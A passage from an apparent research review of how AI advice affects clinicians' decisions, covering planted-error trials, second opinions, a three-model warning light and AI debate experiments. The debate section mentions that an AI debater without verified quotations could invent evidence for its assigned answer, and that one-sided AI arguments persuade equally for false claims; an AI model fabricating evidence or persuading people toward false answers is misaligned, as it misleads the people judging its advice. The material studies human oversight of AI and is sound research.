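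The trial by Jabbour and colleagues gives a rough idea of how often an adviser can go wrong before it does more harm than good. If a fraction *x* of the predictions came from the biased model and the rest from the standard one, the gains and losses would cancel when 2.9(1 − *x*) = 11.3*x*, or *x* = 0.20. So an adviser that behaved like the biased model in more than about one case in five would make these clinicians' decisions worse on average.

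### Higher accuracy and false reliance in the same physicians

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured the benefit and harm of AI advice together, using mistakes that a model had made by itself. Their system searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, then answers a question and cites the passages it used. In this experiment, its answers came from Llama-4 Scout, which a hospital could run on its own computers.

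Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. For each question, they first chose an answer alone. They then saw the AI's answer and the cited passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and decided whether to change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

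The published counts are detailed enough to reconstruct what happened in each situation:

| Physician's first answer | AI's answer | Decisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

When a physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer in 17 of 48 decisions. This seems to have depended heavily on the passages the AI cited. Physicians kept the right answer in 23 of 25 decisions when they thought no passage supported the AI's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. They often failed to notice when a passage was about the right disease or drug but didn't contain the fact needed to answer the question.

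The same cue helped when the AI was right. Physicians who had started with a wrong answer switched to the AI's in 93 of 121 decisions when a passage seemed supportive, but in only 17 of 50 when none did.

Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations experimentally, so the citations may not have caused these differences. Physicians who already found the AI's answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it. The overall gain is also uncertain because no physician got a second look at a question without AI, and some might have corrected themselves anyway.

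### What planted errors and written cases leave open

Planting errors in the AI's advice is a good way to test whether wrong advice causes wrong decisions, because researchers can give two groups of physicians the same case, change only the advice and compare their decisions. But a model's real mistakes may differ from planted ones. Real mistakes probably occur more often on difficult or misleading cases, where physicians would make mistakes even without advice.

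In the copilot trial, physicians who saw a wrong main suggestion from the copilot gave a matching first diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). The researchers also ran the copilot in the background for physicians who could not see it, and their first diagnosis matched its wrong suggestion in 19 of 47 consultations (40%). Many of the matches were therefore probably mistakes the physicians would have made without the copilot, rather than over-reliance on it, and the difference between the groups could be due to chance. Seeing correct suggestions seems to have helped, since physicians' first diagnoses matched 82% of those they saw and 64% of those they did not see.

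Several of the other studies lack this baseline. Diagnostic Imaging notes that Dratsch and colleagues did not compare their results with radiologists reading without AI. The drop from 79.7% to 19.8% is between results with right suggestions and results with wrong ones, so it combines any benefit from the right suggestions with the harm from the wrong ones. The gap between the two groups in the trial by Qazi and colleagues also combines these effects. Neither study shows how much worse the misled physicians did than they would have done without AI.

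The advice was also wrong more often than a hospital would accept. It was wrong for half of the misled group's cases in Qazi and colleagues' trial, 30% of the test mammograms in Dratsch and colleagues' trial, and a quarter of the X-rays in Gaube and colleagues' trial. With 30% of suggestions wrong, the inexperienced radiologists' overall accuracy works out at about 62%. If only 5% were wrong and the radiologists reacted in the same way, it would be about 77%.

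Physicians might react differently to newer models, which make fewer mistakes than GPT-4 or Llama-4 Scout. People who see frequent errors may become suspicious, while those who use a system that is almost always right may stop checking it. Each mistake a newer model makes could therefore be more likely to go unnoticed. Experiments with a handful of cases can't settle this, because seeing how reliance develops over months requires observing routine practice.

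Written cases differ from practice in other ways that could make the harm smaller or larger. Participants may take less care because a wrong answer hurts nobody, and they can't re-examine the patient and change course, as Ms. Kim's physician could. But a physician with a full waiting room has less time to check a recommendation than a volunteer with 75 minutes for six cases.

### What a second adviser would have to change

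In the dermatology experiment, the physicians' final answers were wrong in 128 of the 736 decisions. In 17 of these, a physician had dropped a right answer after seeing wrong advice. A second adviser that prevented all 17 changes would raise accuracy by 2.3 percentage points.

A second adviser could have helped more in the 61 decisions where physicians kept a wrong answer although the AI had given the right one. If it had agreed with the AI and persuaded the physician each time, accuracy would have risen by 8.3 percentage points. In another 44 decisions, the physician and the AI were both wrong, so a second adviser could have helped only by giving the right answer itself and convincing the physician to prefer it. That could have raised accuracy by up to 6 points.

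A second adviser therefore has to disagree when the first is wrong and agree when it is right. Mistakes in either direction do harm. Suppose the second adviser wrongly contradicted the first in a tenth of the decisions where the first could correct the physician, and physicians ignored the first AI each time. About 11 of the 110 corrections would be lost. To make up for them, the second adviser would have to prevent 11 of the 17 cases in which physicians abandoned a correct answer, unless its agreement in other cases persuaded more physicians to accept right advice.

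How often a second AI adviser disagrees with the first when the first is wrong depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If researchers insert a false diagnosis into one model's answer, a second model that reads the same case is unlikely to repeat it and will often give the right answer. But if both models learned the same outdated dose, they will agree on it. A trial that used only planted errors would probably overstate how well a second adviser would protect against errors in a hospital. At least some of the wrong advice should therefore be mistakes that the models made themselves.

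## Experiments that give people a second opinion or opposing arguments

Lu and colleagues tested second opinions in three preregistered experiments. Online crowd workers judged whether the same 20 film reviews were positive or negative, and the reviewers' own star ratings determined the correct answers. Everyone saw an AI model's answer for each review, and the model was right on 15 of the 20.

### A second opinion on every review

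The first experiment had 428 participants. A control group saw only the AI's answer, while three other groups also saw another worker's answer, without reasons. These workers had answered without seeing the AI's answer, and the researchers chose workers who agreed with it about 77%, 51% or 30% of the time.

All three groups showed less over-reliance and more under-reliance than the control group. The table gives each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual results vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

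| How often the second opinion agreed with the AI | Fall in over-reliance | Rise in under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| 77% | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| 51% | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| 30% | 0.44 | 0.22 |

When the second opinion usually agreed with the AI, over-reliance fell by 12.0 percentage points and under-reliance rose by only 6.1. Accuracy still didn't improve, because the AI was right 75% of the time. The net change in accuracy was 0.25 × 12.0 − 0.75 × 6.1, a drop of about 1.6 points, which could be due to chance. The same two changes would leave accuracy about the same if the AI were right 66% of the time, and would lower accuracy by 4.3 points if it were right 90% of the time.

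In the second experiment, with 516 participants, the researchers told some people that the second opinions came from another AI model. Under-reliance again rose in every group that saw second opinions. Over-reliance fell in three of the four groups, but not among people who saw a supposed second AI that usually agreed with the first. Accuracy fell significantly in that group and among people who saw the opinions of workers who rarely agreed with the AI. Overall, it made no significant difference whether participants thought the opinions came from a person or an AI.

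But the researchers had just relabelled the same workers' answers as a second AI's, so the experiment shows how people react to the label rather than what a real second model would do. A real model might be right more often than the workers, or it might repeat the first model's mistakes.

### Why disagreement also lowers trust in right answers

The second opinions were less accurate than the AI. The three sets of workers were right on about 72%, 52% and 42% of reviews, compared with 75% for the AI. Because each review had only two possible answers, these figures follow from how often the workers agreed with the AI when it was right and when it was wrong. Even the workers who usually agreed with the AI contradicted it on about 4.7 of the 20 reviews, and the AI was right on more than half of those (2.7).

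Participants could not easily tell when the AI was wrong. Lu and colleagues fitted a statistical model of how likely people were to follow the AI, and the probabilities given here are converted from its results for a typical participant and review. When a worker who usually agreed with the AI contradicted it, the probability of following the AI was 67% if the AI was right, compared with 87% in the control group. If the AI was wrong, the probability was 55%, compared with 79%. The disagreement made people less likely to follow the AI by about the same amount in both cases.

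One explanation is that participants saw two conflicting answers and no reasons for either. To benefit, they had to work out which was right, but it is easier to decide that the AI is less reliable than it seemed and trust it a little less in every case. Another result fits this explanation. When the AI was wrong, participants in the first experiment followed it less than the control group did, even if the second opinion agreed with it.

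They also worked very fast. The median participant finished the first experiment in 176 seconds, less than nine seconds for each review of nearly 300 words, so few can have read the reviews in full. A physician thinking about one patient might well make better use of a disagreement.

Anything that makes people override a mostly accurate AI more often risks doing more harm than good. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75% of the time, and overriding its advice was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

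### Second opinions on request

In the third experiment, with 336 participants, a control group again saw only the AI's answer, while the others could click a button to see another worker's answer. Only a little over a third of those with the button ever clicked it. Among everyone who had it, under-reliance still rose (by 0.12 to 0.16 standard deviations), and over-reliance did not fall significantly.

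Results were more encouraging for the 31 people who asked for a second opinion at least once and whose second opinions came from workers who usually agreed with the AI. The researchers matched each of them to a similar person in the control group. Over-reliance was 47% among those who asked and 61% among their matches, with no significant rise in under-reliance. Accuracy was 73% and 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Another 44 people asked and got opinions from workers who rarely agreed with the AI. Their over-reliance also fell, but their under-reliance rose.

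This is fairly weak evidence that asking for a second opinion helps. People who chose to ask may already have been more doubtful about the AI, and matching them on characteristics such as age and education can't rule that out. The 31 people were also not very good at choosing when to ask, requesting a second opinion on 51% of the reviews the AI got wrong and 47% of those it got right.

### One, three or five AI advisers

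*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) used real AI models that made different predictions. Working in Japanese, 260 crowd workers each predicted 50 outcomes of one of three kinds: whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. Participants answered alone, then saw advice from one, three or five models with a short explanation from each, and answered again. Every model was right on exactly 70% of the cases.

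Three advisers led to better decisions than one on two of the tasks. Average accuracy on the income task was 73.7% with three advisers and 70.6% with one, and median accuracy on the dating task was 68% with three and 64% with one. Results on the reoffending task did not differ significantly, and five advisers gave no further benefit on any task. No participants saw the majority's answer as a single recommendation, so the gain may have come from better advice rather than from seeing several answers.

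The next table covers the participants with three advisers, in cases where their first answer differed from the majority's.

| Task | Switched to a right majority: unanimous / split | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority: unanimous / split |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% / 46% | 21% / 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% / 31% | 42% / 75% |
| Dating | 59% / 37% | 32% / 65% |

A single dissenting model made people much more likely to keep a right answer, but also much less likely to correct a wrong one. When all three models were wrong together, most people who had started with the right answer gave it up. On the income task, they kept it 21% of the time, compared with 49% for people whose single adviser was wrong. The cases may explain some of this difference, since three models are most likely to be wrong together when the wrong answer looks plausible. With five advisers split three to two,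 seeing the advice did not significantly improve accuracy on any task.

### Explaining the case against the AI

If disagreement without reasons makes people distrust everything, reasons for the other answer might help them choose. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, tested this with 178 lay participants, who judged whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. A model predicted the answer for each review, and some participants also saw highlighted words that supported its prediction. One group also saw another model's opposite prediction and the words supporting it, which the researchers call a dissenting explanation.

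People who saw the dissenting explanation followed the main model's wrong predictions significantly less often than people who saw only the main model's explanation. Their accuracy did not change significantly, and they reported the least trust in the AI's predictions. They also over-relied on the AI less than people who saw one model's evidence for both answers. This suggests that it may matter that another model reached a different conclusion, since the benefit probably did not come just from having more to read.

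However, the researchers chose only reviews on which the two models disagreed, and the main model was right on just 12 of them. With an AI that weak, extra under-reliance lowers accuracy less than it would with a better one. The result is good evidence that a dissenting explanation reduces over-reliance, but it doesn't show that one would improve the decisions of a physician with an accurate recommender.

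### Judging a debate

In a debate, each AI agent can also answer the other's arguments. Experiments usually compare debate with a single AI adviser. Each question has two possible answers, and the researchers assign the adviser one to argue for, which is wrong about half the time. The human judge doesn't know which answer is right.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked human judges questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, which could read the story, argued for different answers over three rounds. Software marked the quotations that matched the text, so the judges knew which were real. The single adviser used for comparison had as many words as the two debaters combined.

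In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 judges to assess health claims about COVID-19, for example that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. Half of the judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. Judges could question the advisers, which were copies of GPT-4o that cited reference sources.

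In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), participants judged claims about unfamiliar science and technology, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the adviser. Each judged only one claim, and about half began with a false belief about the general topic.

| Study | Arrangement | Accuracy without or before AI | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
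| Khan and colleagues | Debate | 60% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Single adviser | 60% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The large gain on the story questions depended on evidence that the judges could trust. In a feedback survey, 81% of the judges who replied said they relied mostly on the quotations. When judges chose the wrong side of a debate, the most common reason was that the agent with the right answer had quoted poorly. When a single adviser misled them, it was usually because they couldn't get it to reveal the passages that contradicted its answer. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, an agent could invent a story in which its answer was correct. A clinical system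 could similarly provide verified quotations from a patient's record.

The newest result, from the study by Carro and colleagues, is less certain than it looks. The debate group started at 41%, 10 points below the single-adviser group. On a question with two answers, people who change their minds at random will drift towards 50%, so good arguments may not explain the whole rise. The groups finished about 9 points apart, and with only 80 to 90 people in each, that difference could be due to chance.

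Several judges did better than one. After a debate, a vote that gave more weight to confident judges was right 65.3% of the time. Letting the judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further.

### An adviser that is usually right

An adviser that argues for the wrong answer half the time does not represent a clinical recommender well, but Rahman and colleagues' results can be split by whether the adviser was right. Judges reached 84% accuracy when the single adviser argued for the right answer and 37% when it argued for the wrong one. With debate they reached 70%, much better than with a wrong adviser but clearly worse than with a right one.

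If people had reacted in the same way to a more reliable adviser, one that was right 70% of the time would have matched the debate, and one that was right 90% of the time would have brought their accuracy to 0.9 × 84 + 0.1 × 37, or about 79%. People would probably have trusted the adviser more if they knew it was usually right, which would have helped when it was right and hurt when it was wrong. So debate may protect people from wrong advice and still lead to worse decisions overall than a good single recommender.

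*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that when people had little confidence in their own answer, one-sided arguments from AI models were equally persuasive for true and false claims. People who were already confident of the truth were harder to mislead. But confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

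### From lay people to physicians

No published study appears to have used clinicians to replicate the experiments by Lu and colleagues. *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (2024) has a related design, in which physicians saw results from randomized trials beside a machine-learning system's output, which sometimes agreed with the trials and sometimes conflicted with them. But the conflict was between an AI and a trial rather than between two AI advisers. The study also examined physicians' confidence in a treatment and how reliable they thought the model was, which doesn't show whether they chose correctly.

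Expertise could change the results a great deal. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists gave up a right answer for wrong AI advice in 82 of 569 cases. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they accepted its answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases, missing 1,245 corrections. A second opinion that made these physicians more sceptical of the AI would be close to useless, while one that supported right advice could help a lot. But physicians in the other dermatology experiment, described earlier, accepted 110 of 171 corrections, so the effect of a second adviser probably depends on how much physicians trust the first.

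The chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues suggests that the label on the advice may matter as little to physicians as it did to the crowd workers.

In the interviews for *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, a few highly experienced clinicians said they already turn to AI when they remain unsure about a possible skin cancer, much as they would ask a colleague. Asking only when unsure saves time and avoids needless disagreement, but it can't catch a mistake that the clinician feels sure about.

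Time is a bigger problem for debate than for a bare second opinion. Sessions in the COVID-19 experiment took about 11 minutes each, which is a long time for Ms. Kim's physician to spend reading arguments. A shorter format might be enough, because judges of the story questions were equally accurate whether they could question the debaters or only read a finished transcript of up to 900 words.

Physicians are also legally responsible for what they decide, whereas the crowd workers risked at most a small bonus. Clinicians interviewed for *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support in medical emergencies, worried about the legal consequences of disagreeing with an AI's recommendation, particularly one included in the patient's record. With two opposing recommendations on record, a physician has to disagree with one of them. The second might make it easier to reject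 a bad first recommendation, or it might leave a written argument for the treatment she decided against.

In all of the second-opinion and debate experiments, participants chose between two answers, one of which was right. They could therefore find the right answer by ruling out the wrong one, which is not possible in a treatment decision like Ms. Kim's.

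## Physician trials of a multi-model warning and of several options

Two randomized trials from 2026 resemble clinical practice more closely, because their participants were physicians with more than two answers to choose from. In one, three AI models controlled a warning light shown beside a single recommendation. In the other, physicians saw either one treatment plan or several from the same model.

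### Three models behind one warning light

The research group at Lahore University of Management Sciences that had earlier measured the harm from planted errors then tested a remedy. Seventy-two physicians, all required to have at least 10 hours of training in using language models, diagnosed six vignettes. For each case, a web page offered a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation that the researchers had prepared in advance so that physicians' prompting skill could not affect the advice. Physicians could choose whether to open it and could also use conventional references. The researchers had planted a clinically significant error in three of the six recommendations.

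The control group saw the recommendation as plain text. Physicians in the treatment group also saw two cues when they opened it. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test sets, as a reminder that the model makes mistakes. The second was a percentage and a coloured light for the specific case. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average rating set the colour. As in the trial plan described earlier, the light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the test sets, green only if it was 100%, and orange in between. According to the registry entry from Lahore University of Management Sciences, the usual warning about AI errors stays on the screen even when the light is green.

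Suppose ChatGPT's accuracy on the test sets is 90% (an invented figure). Ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% average 85%, so the light is red. But if two models give 100% and the third gives 75%, the average is about 92% and the light is orange, despite the low third rating. That rating would have to fall below 70% to turn the light red. The physician can't tell this split from three ratings of 92%. A green light requires ratings of 100% from all three models, so it is probably rare.

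Advice that gets a red light may still be more likely right than wrong. If the models' confidence is a good guide to accuracy, a recommendation with an average confidence of 85% gets a red light but is right 85 times out of 100. A physician who rejected every such recommendation would lose a lot of good advice.

### What a gain of 7.6 points could mean

Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The warning probably helped in this experiment, but the benefit could be anything from trivial to large.

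The score covers more than the final diagnosis. Syfrah (2026), which reproduces the registry entry, lists the points available for each case. Physicians get 18 points for naming the most accurate leading diagnosis, or 9 for a reasonable alternative. They also get a point for each plausible diagnosis on their list, for correct supporting and opposing findings, and for each suitable next step. If each of the three listed diagnoses can earn one point for supporting findings and one for opposing findings, the maximum is 30. A gain of 7.6% would then be about 2.3 points per case. The treatment group could gain that much by naming the right disease in one more case out of eight, or through many small improvements in reasoning.

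In the earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians given advice with planted errors scored 14 points lower, after adjustment, than those given error-free advice. The warning would close about half of a gap that size. This comparison is rough because the trials used different physicians and different sets of recommendations.

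The effect on over-reliance and under-reliance matters more for a hospital. The registry entry focuses mainly on cases with flawed advice and lists a comparison between colours as a secondary aim. But the trial's summary gives only a single difference between the groups and doesn't break it down by colour or by whether the advice was right.

The breakdown matters because warnings that produce the same trial result could have different effects in a hospital where the AI is wrong less often. If the 7.6 points are an average over all six cases, a warning that had no effect when the advice was right must have added 15.2 points when the advice was wrong. If the warning instead subtracted 1 point when the advice was right, it must have added 16.2 when the advice was wrong, and if it subtracted 3, it must have added 18.2.

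| Share of advice that is wrong | No loss when advice is right | 1-point loss | 3-point loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (as in the trial) | +7.6 | +7.6 | +7.6 |
| 20% | +3.0 | +2.4 | +1.2 |
| 5% | +0.8 | −0.1 | −1.9 |

If 5% of the advice were wrong, a one-point loss on the other 95% would cancel the benefit. The warning might instead have made physicians reason more carefully in every case, which would help even with a very accurate AI.

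### Which part of the warning worked

Physicians in the treatment group saw the accuracy figure and the light together, so either could have produced the whole gain. Telling physicians how often ChatGPT gets test questions wrong might be enough to make them read its advice more critically. That would also take far fewer resources than consulting three models about every patient.

Even if the light improved physicians' diagnoses, the trial doesn't show that three models are needed, because no group saw a light based on GPT-5.1's confidence alone. The researchers averaged several models because a single one might be badly calibrated, meaning its stated confidence doesn't match how often it is right. This precaution is sensible, but only a comparison with a single-model light could show whether it improved diagnoses. A group whose lights changed colour at random would also have been informative,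 because a red light might make physicians look again whether or not it marks the right cases.

The participants could also see that the experiment was about errors. According to the registry entry, only the people scoring the answers were blinded to group assignment. A physician who sees a red light in a study about AI advice may well guess that the researchers have planted a mistake and look for it. The same physician might not look for one on an ordinary ward after seeing dozens of red lights that week.

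Planted errors are probably easier for other models to catch than mistakes the models share. This applied even to GPT-5.1, which supplied both the recommendations and one of the three ratings, because it had not made the planted errors itself. GPT-5.1 might rate its own mistakes highly, and its rating would make up a third of the average.

The other two models may not be very independent of each other either. In Kohli's test of nine models, described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most correlated errors of any pair. That test used sentence pairs rather than patients, so the correlation could be lower in medicine. But if all three models make the same mistake about a disease, the light will be orange or green, which gives the physician a reason to trust the mistake.

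### One plan, several options, or plans to avoid

In the sepsis experiment that included Ms. Kim's case, the model itself produced the wrong advice. The system that Sivaraman and colleagues used groups 100 past patients similar to the current one by which of twelve treatment plans they received. It predicts each plan's risk of death from the share of patients in its group who died. The average group has only about eight people, so some of these predictions probably rest on very few cases.

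The researchers first tested the system on the records of 6,928 patients whose data were not used to train it. They estimated that following its recommendations would have led to better outcomes overall than the original clinicians' decisions. The advantage disappeared in the two groups for whom physicians most wanted help, patients whose plausible treatments differed widely and patients with abnormal results across many organ systems. In both groups the estimates slightly favoured the clinicians, although that could be due to chance.

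The six vignettes all describe complex patients. The researchers randomly assigned 228 US critical care physicians to one of three formats:

- Recommended Treatment showed the plan with the lowest predicted risk of death.
- Options to Consider showed the two or three plans with the lowest predicted risk.
- Options to Avoid showed the one to three plans with the highest predicted risk.

Each physician decided four to six cases and received no advice on one of them, chosen at random. These unaided decisions provide a baseline, which several of the earlier studies lacked. A decision counted as optimal if the physician picked a plan that the expert panel had rated highest for that patient. Each case had 14 to 16 plans to choose from, of which one to four were optimal.

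Less directive advice made physicians more susceptible to a bad recommendation. Earlier research had suggested it would protect them, because they would have to make their own choice.

| Advice shown | Optimal decisions | Expected if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| Recommended Treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to Consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to Avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

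The only two rows that differed significantly from each other were Recommended Treatment and Options to Avoid (*p* = 0.002). Recommended Treatment did better than no advice by 9.2 percentage points, but this could be due to chance (*p* = 0.077), as could its lead over Options to Consider (*p* = 0.14). Neither list of options differed significantly from no advice. So the experiment doesn't establish that physicians did better with any format than without advice.

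The significant result depends somewhat on the method. The researchers had originally planned to analyse the full seven-point ratings rather than the share of optimal decisions. There, Recommended Treatment still beat Options to Avoid, but the difference was barely significant (*p* = 0.049). In a further analysis, they counted any plan rated at least 6, or the best available, as good enough, and adjusted for the quality of the advice. Recommended Treatment then did significantly better than both lists and better than no advice. This suggests that the format itself has some value, but the adjusted comparison assumes equally good advice, and a hospital has to use whatever advice its system produces.

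### How physicians improved weak advice

Physicians who saw a single recommendation made optimal decisions far more often than the recommendation was optimal. They may have ignored it when it was bad, but Sivaraman and colleagues looked for a subtler effect. They placed the plans on a grid, with fluid choices along one side and vasopressor choices along the other, and called a plan "adjacent" if it differed from the AI's plan by one step in only one of the two choices. For example, if the AI recommends more than a litre of fluid and no vasopressor, giving up to a litre with no vasopressor is adjacent.

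Physicians who saw the recommendation chose the recommended plan in 26.8% of decisions, while unaided physicians chose it in 8.0%. The increase was about as large when the advice was poor as when it was good, which looks like over-reliance.

By contrast, physicians who saw the advice chose an adjacent plan less often than unaided physicians did when the advice was good (21.3% against 48.7%), and more often when it was poor (38.8% against 25.5%). The increase alone could be due to chance, but it differs significantly from the decrease. When the advice was poor, adjacent plans were much more likely to be optimal than plans further away.

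In Ms. Kim's case, for example, the share of physicians who chose a conditional plan, starting a vasopressor only if fluid did not work, was 24 percentage points higher among those who saw a recommendation than among unaided physicians. The AI could not have recommended this, because none of its twelve plans was conditional.

Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that an unexpected recommendation made physicians reassess the patient and then move partway towards it. They usually accepted the AI's advice about fluid and adjusted the vasopressors. After each case, physicians who saw a single recommendation were also more likely to report that the AI had given them an initial plan or made them second-guess their own.

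Alternatively, the physicians may have compromised without much reassessment, and the compromise happened to be a good one. Suppose the AI recommends no fluid, a physician was going to give two litres, and the experts think half a litre is best. Moving towards the AI helps even if the physician has learned nothing about the patient. If the experts think three litres is best, the same movement does harm. With only six cases, the results could easily depend on where the best plans happened to lie on the grid. The researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, to explain the main result, so it should be tested in a new experiment with more patients.

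### Opposing options from one system

The lists were less useful. When the plans in Options to Consider were poor, unaided physicians chose them in 1.8% of decisions, while physicians who saw the list chose them in 17.8%. Seeing the list also made physicians more likely to choose good plans, from 29.7% to 57.2%. The two increases did not differ significantly, so the physicians apparently could not tell a good list from a bad one.

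The Options to Avoid list changed physicians' choices little when its warnings were sound, since they seldom chose those plans anyway. When the list warned against a good plan, physicians chose the listed plans in only 4.1% of decisions, compared with 15.5% without advice.

One physician who saw several options wrote, "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence." Six participants, five of them in the Options to Consider group, complained that the options were inconsistent with each other. In the Options to Avoid group, 23 said they would rather know what to do than what not to do. Seven participants wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the case, but five of them had seen a single recommendation. One said it felt as if somebody was watching and judging the decision.

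A minority made these comments, and the three formats got similar usability ratings. A few people took the conflicting options as a sign that the case had no single right answer. This was reasonable, because the experts thought at least three plans would probably help each patient. A list can convey this uncertainty accurately without helping the physician choose better.

Time may have been a factor. The median decision took 106 seconds, which is enough to read a vignette and react to one plan but not long to work out why a system recommends two opposing plans. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest showing one recommendation first and letting physicians open the alternatives.

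Most participants were academic specialists, and more than three-quarters rated themselves experts in treating sepsis. Less experienced physicians might be less able to improve on a poor plan. If so, a single recommendation would be riskier for them, though they might also find a list of conflicting options harder to use.

### One graded answer, or several answers

Neither trial compared several independent advisers with one. The warning trial used three models, but physicians saw one diagnosis and a grade for it. In the sepsis experiment, some physicians saw several answers, but one model produced them all.

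The comparison groups also differ. Physicians in the warning trial did better with the warning than with unmarked advice, half of which was wrong. But everyone could consult ChatGPT, so the trial didn't test whether physicians with the warning did better than they would have without AI. The sepsis experiment included decisions made without AI, and no format clearly improved on them.

The two results are compatible because in both trials the better-performing group had a single concrete proposal and some reason to question it. In the warning trial the reason was the accuracy figure or the light, and in the sepsis experiment it was probably the disagreement between the AI's plan and the physician's own judgement. Perhaps one proposal is easier to check against the patient's condition than several are, provided something prompts the physician to check it.

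These results make it hard to predict how physicians would react to a second adviser, because one that disagrees both casts doubt on the first plan and adds another. If physicians treat the disagreement mainly as a warning, they may check the case again and benefit, as they seem to have done with the light. If they treat it as another option, they may be as frustrated as the physicians who saw opposing plans.

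The source of the disagreement could also matter. A system that recommends both fluid and a diuretic seems to contradict itself, and a physician may reasonably conclude that it can't determine which treatment is right. Disagreement between two systems looks more like the familiar case of two colleagues with different views. Lists from one model can't show whether physicians would handle disagreement between systems better.

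### The search for a direct comparison

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned physicians to one AI adviser or several and then measured how many of their decisions were correct. The psychiatry study by Koh and colleagues, described earlier, comes close but collected clinicians' ratings instead of counting correct decisions.

*A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* reports a study of stroke treatment in which 12 physicians, from juniors to experts, assessed patients. The researchers randomly assigned each patient to review with or without support from a multi-agent system. This design can show whether the system helps, but not whether one model would have helped as much, because no physician had a single-model version.

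*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* compared the influence of several human opinions with that of one AI suggestion. Eighty-six intensive care doctors chose doses of two drugs for written cases. Depending on the case, they saw no extra information, the doses that other doctors had prescribed, an AI suggestion, or an AI suggestion with an explanation. The AI suggestion significantly changed their prescriptions, but the other doctors' doses did not. This is a reason to doubt that a group of opinions automatically influences doctors more than one recommendation does. But the experiment measured how much the doses changed, which does not show whether the prescriptions improved.

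Other studies have compared one AI agent with several but did not test whether either improved physicians' decisions. In *Lessons Learned from Evaluation of LLM based Multi-agents in Safer Therapy Recommendation* (2025), a single "general practitioner" agent that reasoned in intermediate steps did as well as a team of agents at recommending treatment for patients whose medicines for different conditions conflict. *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) reports better diagnoses from councils of models, especially when the individual models are not among the strongest, and recommends testing the councils with physicians next.

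Everett and colleagues varied how physicians used AI, presenting it as either a first or a second opinion. According to Bokov and colleagues, physicians did better with either arrangement than with conventional resources, but physicians working with the AI were not clearly better than the AI alone. When the AI gave a second opinion, the first was the physician's own, so nobody had to choose between two AI systems that disagreed.

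## Ways to show physicians where opinions differ

Suppose three models from different developers are given Ms. Kim's record. Two recommend more than a litre of fluid, and the third recommends a vasopressor because of the crackles in her lungs. Her physician's screen could show the majority answer, the vote count, all three answers, the arguments on each side, or no recommendation. Researchers have tested some displays of this kind with physicians, but usually with only one AI system.

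### A table comparing the physician with the AI

Everett and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to compare its own opinion with the physician's. Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to complete up to six vignettes. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted each case into the system and read its five ranked diagnoses and seven suggested next steps before answering. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians first answered using ordinary references. They then pasted in the case and their answers, read the AI's output, and kept or changed their answers.

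The system could then show both opinions in a table. Each row listed a possible diagnosis, who had proposed it (the physician, the AI or both), and a short comment on the evidence for and against it. The AI-second group was supposed to see this table automatically, while the AI-first group could choose whether to look at it.

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary references | 75% |
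| AI-second group | 82% |
| AI-first group | 85% |
| AI alone (the paper gives both figures) | 87% or 90% |

Both groups did significantly better than physicians with ordinary references, and neither did significantly worse than the AI alone. The 3-point difference between the groups could be due to chance, since the researchers designed the trial to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, with a plausible range of about 1 to 16. In the AI-second group, physicians scored higher on those decisions after seeing the AI's opinion in 36% of cases, and lower in 8%.

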